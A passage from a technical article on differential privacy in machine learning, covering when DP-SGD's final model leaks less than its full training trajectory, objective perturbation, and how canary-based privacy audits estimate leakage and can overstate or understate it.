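and any steps before the last k add nothing to it. Up to a constant factor, ρ therefore never exceeds RΔ/(ησ_b²), however long training lasts.

This ceiling seldom matters at the scale of the benchmark runs. With 50,000 examples and a clipping limit of 1, Δ is 0.00002. Even with a learning rate of 1 and a set of diameter 1, the privacy loss keeps growing for about 50,000 steps, whereas De and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results after about 2,500. A larger dataset delays the ceiling because it lowers Δ.

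Strong convexity, which a penalty on large weights can provide, helps more because each step then shrinks the distance between the two runs by a fixed factor below 1. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives this factor as max(|1 − ηa|, |1 − ηb|), where a and b are the smallest and largest curvatures of the loss. If ηa is 0.01 and ηb is at most 1, a difference shrinks to about a third of its size in 100 steps. This shrinking is also why the privacy loss levelled off in the least-squares simulations of Lin and colleagues.

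Convexity alone does not ensure that hiding the intermediate weights improves the privacy guarantee. A linear loss is convex, but its gradient is the same at all weights, so one example can push the weights in the same direction at every step. After T full-batch steps, the example has shifted the weights by ηTΔ, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of η√T·σ_b. Substituting their ratio, √T·Δ/σ_b, into the privacy formula gives ρ = TΔ²/(2σ_b²), the same value as for an attacker who sees every step.

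### Neural networks and a counterexample

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a gradient step can push two nearby sets of weights apart. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) nevertheless gives privacy bounds that stop growing with the number of steps for non-convex losses, again with weights in a bounded set, and describes itself as the first study to do so. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, weakened the conditions further, requiring only that the gradient be Hölder continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times some power of the distance between two sets of weights. The ordinary ReLU violates even this condition because its slope jumps at zero, a jump that the Huberized ReLU of Shi and colleagues avoids.

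A bound that stops growing can still be too high to be useful. One such bound is easy to find for any loss with clipped gradients on a bounded set. The two runs are at most R apart before the last step, so the noise added in that step alone limits the privacy loss to about R²/(2η²σ_b²). This is lower than the standard figure only after (R/(ηΔ))² steps, or 2.5 billion in the example above. The published bounds account for more of the noise, but they would have to fall below the standard figure within a few thousand steps to allow less noise in practice.

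No such improvement is possible for general losses. In *It's Our Loss*, Muthu Selva Annamalai (2024) constructed a non-convex loss for which the final weights reveal as much as all the intermediate ones together. The weights encode a running total of the evidence that the target example was in the training data. At each step, the gradient function decodes this total, updates it and encodes it in the next weights. An attacker who knows the encoding can recover the total from the final model. In a test, the measured leakage matched the theoretical limit.

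This is consistent with the bounds for bounded sets, because ordinary DP-SGD does not confine the weights to such a set and the constructed loss need not be smooth. Nobody would train with this loss in practice, but the standard guarantee applies to every loss function, so a better guarantee for the final model has to use some property that real networks have and this loss lacks. Nobody has yet identified a property of ordinary deep networks that gives a much smaller ε at practical run lengths.

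### Adding noise to the objective once

If only the final model matters, the noise does not have to be new at every step. Objective perturbation draws one random vector v and adds the term v·w to the training loss F(w). The older privacy proofs cover the exact minimum of this altered loss, which gradient descent only approaches. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, prove a guarantee for gradient descent that stops after N steps of

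w_{k+1} = w_k − η(∇F(w_k) + v).

At the exact minimum, ∇F(w) = −v, so the released weights correspond to one particular v under each dataset. For two neighbouring datasets, these vectors differ by at most the sensitivity of the gradient, which makes the comparison almost the same as for a single noisy gradient. After finitely many steps, the equation holds only approximately. Watkins and Arora show that different vectors v still lead to different final weights if N is large enough, and that the resulting correction to the budget shrinks geometrically with N.

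For logistic regression with 50,000 examples, features of length at most 1 and a penalty of 0.005‖w‖², their bound gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ when the standard deviation of v is about 4.6 times the sensitivity, ignoring the correction for finite N. By the formula in the first section, a single step of noisy gradient descent needs a noise multiplier of 4.9, and 1,000 steps need a multiplier of 155 each. With objective perturbation, extra steps use no more of the budget, so there is no privacy reason to stop early. With 784 features, the noise raises the expected training objective by only about 0.001.

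The guarantee holds only if the intermediate weights stay secret. Because v is the same at every step, an attacker who saw three consecutive sets of weights could subtract one update from the next, cancel v, and recover the exact difference between two gradients. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, such as the one used in regularised logistic regression. It can therefore apply to the last layer of a pre-trained network, with a suitable loss and penalty, but not to a network that learns its features.

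### How an audit estimates leakage

Since theory gives no better limit for deep networks, researchers measure leakage by attacking trained models. In a typical audit, they choose an unusual example, called a canary, and train many models with it and many without it. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) describes the common version in which the auditor sees only each final model and records its loss on the canary. A low loss suggests that the canary was in the training data. The auditor chooses a threshold for the loss, counts the wrong guesses and calculates

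ε ≥ log((true positive rate − δ)/false positive rate).

Statistical uncertainty limits what an audit can detect. Even if an attack guesses correctly for all 400 models, 200 of each kind, its true error rates could still be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence. The formula then gives a lower bound of 4.0 on ε, the highest any attack could establish with that many models.

Many auditors get around this limit by assuming that the trade-off curve has the same shape as for two Gaussians, and extending it to much lower false positive rates. With the same 400 perfect guesses, this gives an ε of about 26, so a high estimate from a few hundred models depends heavily on the assumed shape. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) points out that the usual audits rely on this assumption and proposes a method that doesn't.

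Another problem is how auditors choose the threshold. Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that many audits try several thresholds and report the one with the highest ε, without correcting for the choice. In simulations with a known privacy level, this method overstated the leakage in up to 19% of audits, when it should do so in at most 5%. Valid alternatives include choosing the threshold on separate models and lowering the claimed confidence to account for the number of thresholds tried.

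Training hundreds of models for an audit takes a lot of computation. A one-run audit takes less but usually gives lower estimates of ε. In this design, which *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses, the auditor prepares many canaries, includes a random half of them in a single training run and guesses which ones were included. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated two one-run audits of a network with a proved ε of 8. The attacker saw every training step in both audits, and the corrected estimates were about 3.1 and 4.4.

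### How the gap depends on the attacker

Dorseuil and colleagues also repeated four earlier audits that trained many models. The table shows the average lower estimate of ε for each audit, first with its original method and then with the best valid method.

| Attacker sees | Attacker can choose | Proved ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | The canary's gradient | 8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
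| Starting and final weights | The canary's gradient at every step | 8 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Final model | The canary and the starting weights | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Final model | The canary only | 8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The estimates come close to the proved ε even when the attacker sees only the final model, as long as the attacker can control the gradients or the starting weights. This agrees with the linear example above, in which one gradient always points the same way. An attacker who can only add an ordinary training example detects much less privacy loss.

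The audits used different data, networks and numbers of models, so their estimates do not rank the attackers exactly. The estimate in the first row is lower than the one in the second, even though an attacker who sees every step also sees the final weights and so can do at least as well as one who sees only those. The last row comes from a 2020 audit that did not use the Gaussian assumption, which partly explains its low estimate. At small budgets, the correction removes most of the evidence. For a proved ε of 1, it lowers the estimate in the first setting from 0.54 to 0.04.

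The most realistic case is an attacker who can add one example and sees only the final model. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) audited small convolutional networks in this setting, with a proved ε of 10 and 400 models per audit.

| Canary | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a wrong label | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Image altered to fool the network | 3.0 | 1.1 |
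| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.5 | 2.9 |

These estimates use the Gaussian assumption and an uncorrected choice of threshold, so properly certified values would probably be lower. The attacks are weaker here because the gradient of a real image changes during training. Modi and colleagues tried to design images that would reproduce a successful gradient attack, but could not control the length of the images' gradients from one epoch to the next.

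If the true ε were 3.5 instead of 10, a trainer aiming for a true ε of 10 could reduce the noise by a factor of 2.6 or take almost seven times as many steps, according to the full-batch formula with δ = 10⁻⁵. But 3.5 is only what these attacks detected, and the true ε may be higher.

### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a privacy claim is false. If a valid lower estimate of ε exceeds the proved value, then, apart from the stated chance of a false alarm, either the program contains a mistake or the proof does not apply to it. Researchers have found real programming errors this way. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method that monitors the gradients during training and can detect a violation before a single run has finished. Valid statistics matter most when testing for violations, because picking the best threshold without correcting for that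 choice could flag a correct program in up to one audit in five.

When the estimate for an attacker is close to the proved ε, no calculation can prove a much smaller ε against that attacker. The high estimates for planted gradients therefore rule out a much smaller ε that holds for every possible gradient, even if the trainer releases only the final model.

A low estimate cannot show that a model is safe, because the attack may be weak, the canary poorly chosen or the number of models too small. Modi and colleagues produced misleadingly low estimates by changing DP-SGD to drop, after each epoch, the five training images in each class with the largest gradients. They proved that this leaves the theoretical ε unchanged. With the canaries in the table above, the change lowered the estimates to between 0 and 0.7 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

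The filter worked by removing the canaries from training, so the low estimates mostly apply to examples the network no longer trained on. It removed up to 10% of the training images, probably including the rare examples that private training already handles badly. The filter also created a weakness, which Modi and colleagues exploited by planting two groups of several hundred gradients that cancelled each other. When the filter removed one group, the other became visible, and the estimate for the whole group rose from 4.4 to 27.3.

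Whether the gap between audits and proofs offers real protection depends partly on who computes the gradients. A company that trains on its own servers and publishes no intermediate weights can rule out planted gradients. In federated learning, many participants compute gradients on their own devices and send them to a server. Participants may submit any gradient they choose, and the server may see every update, so the proved ε is much closer to what an attacker could achieve.
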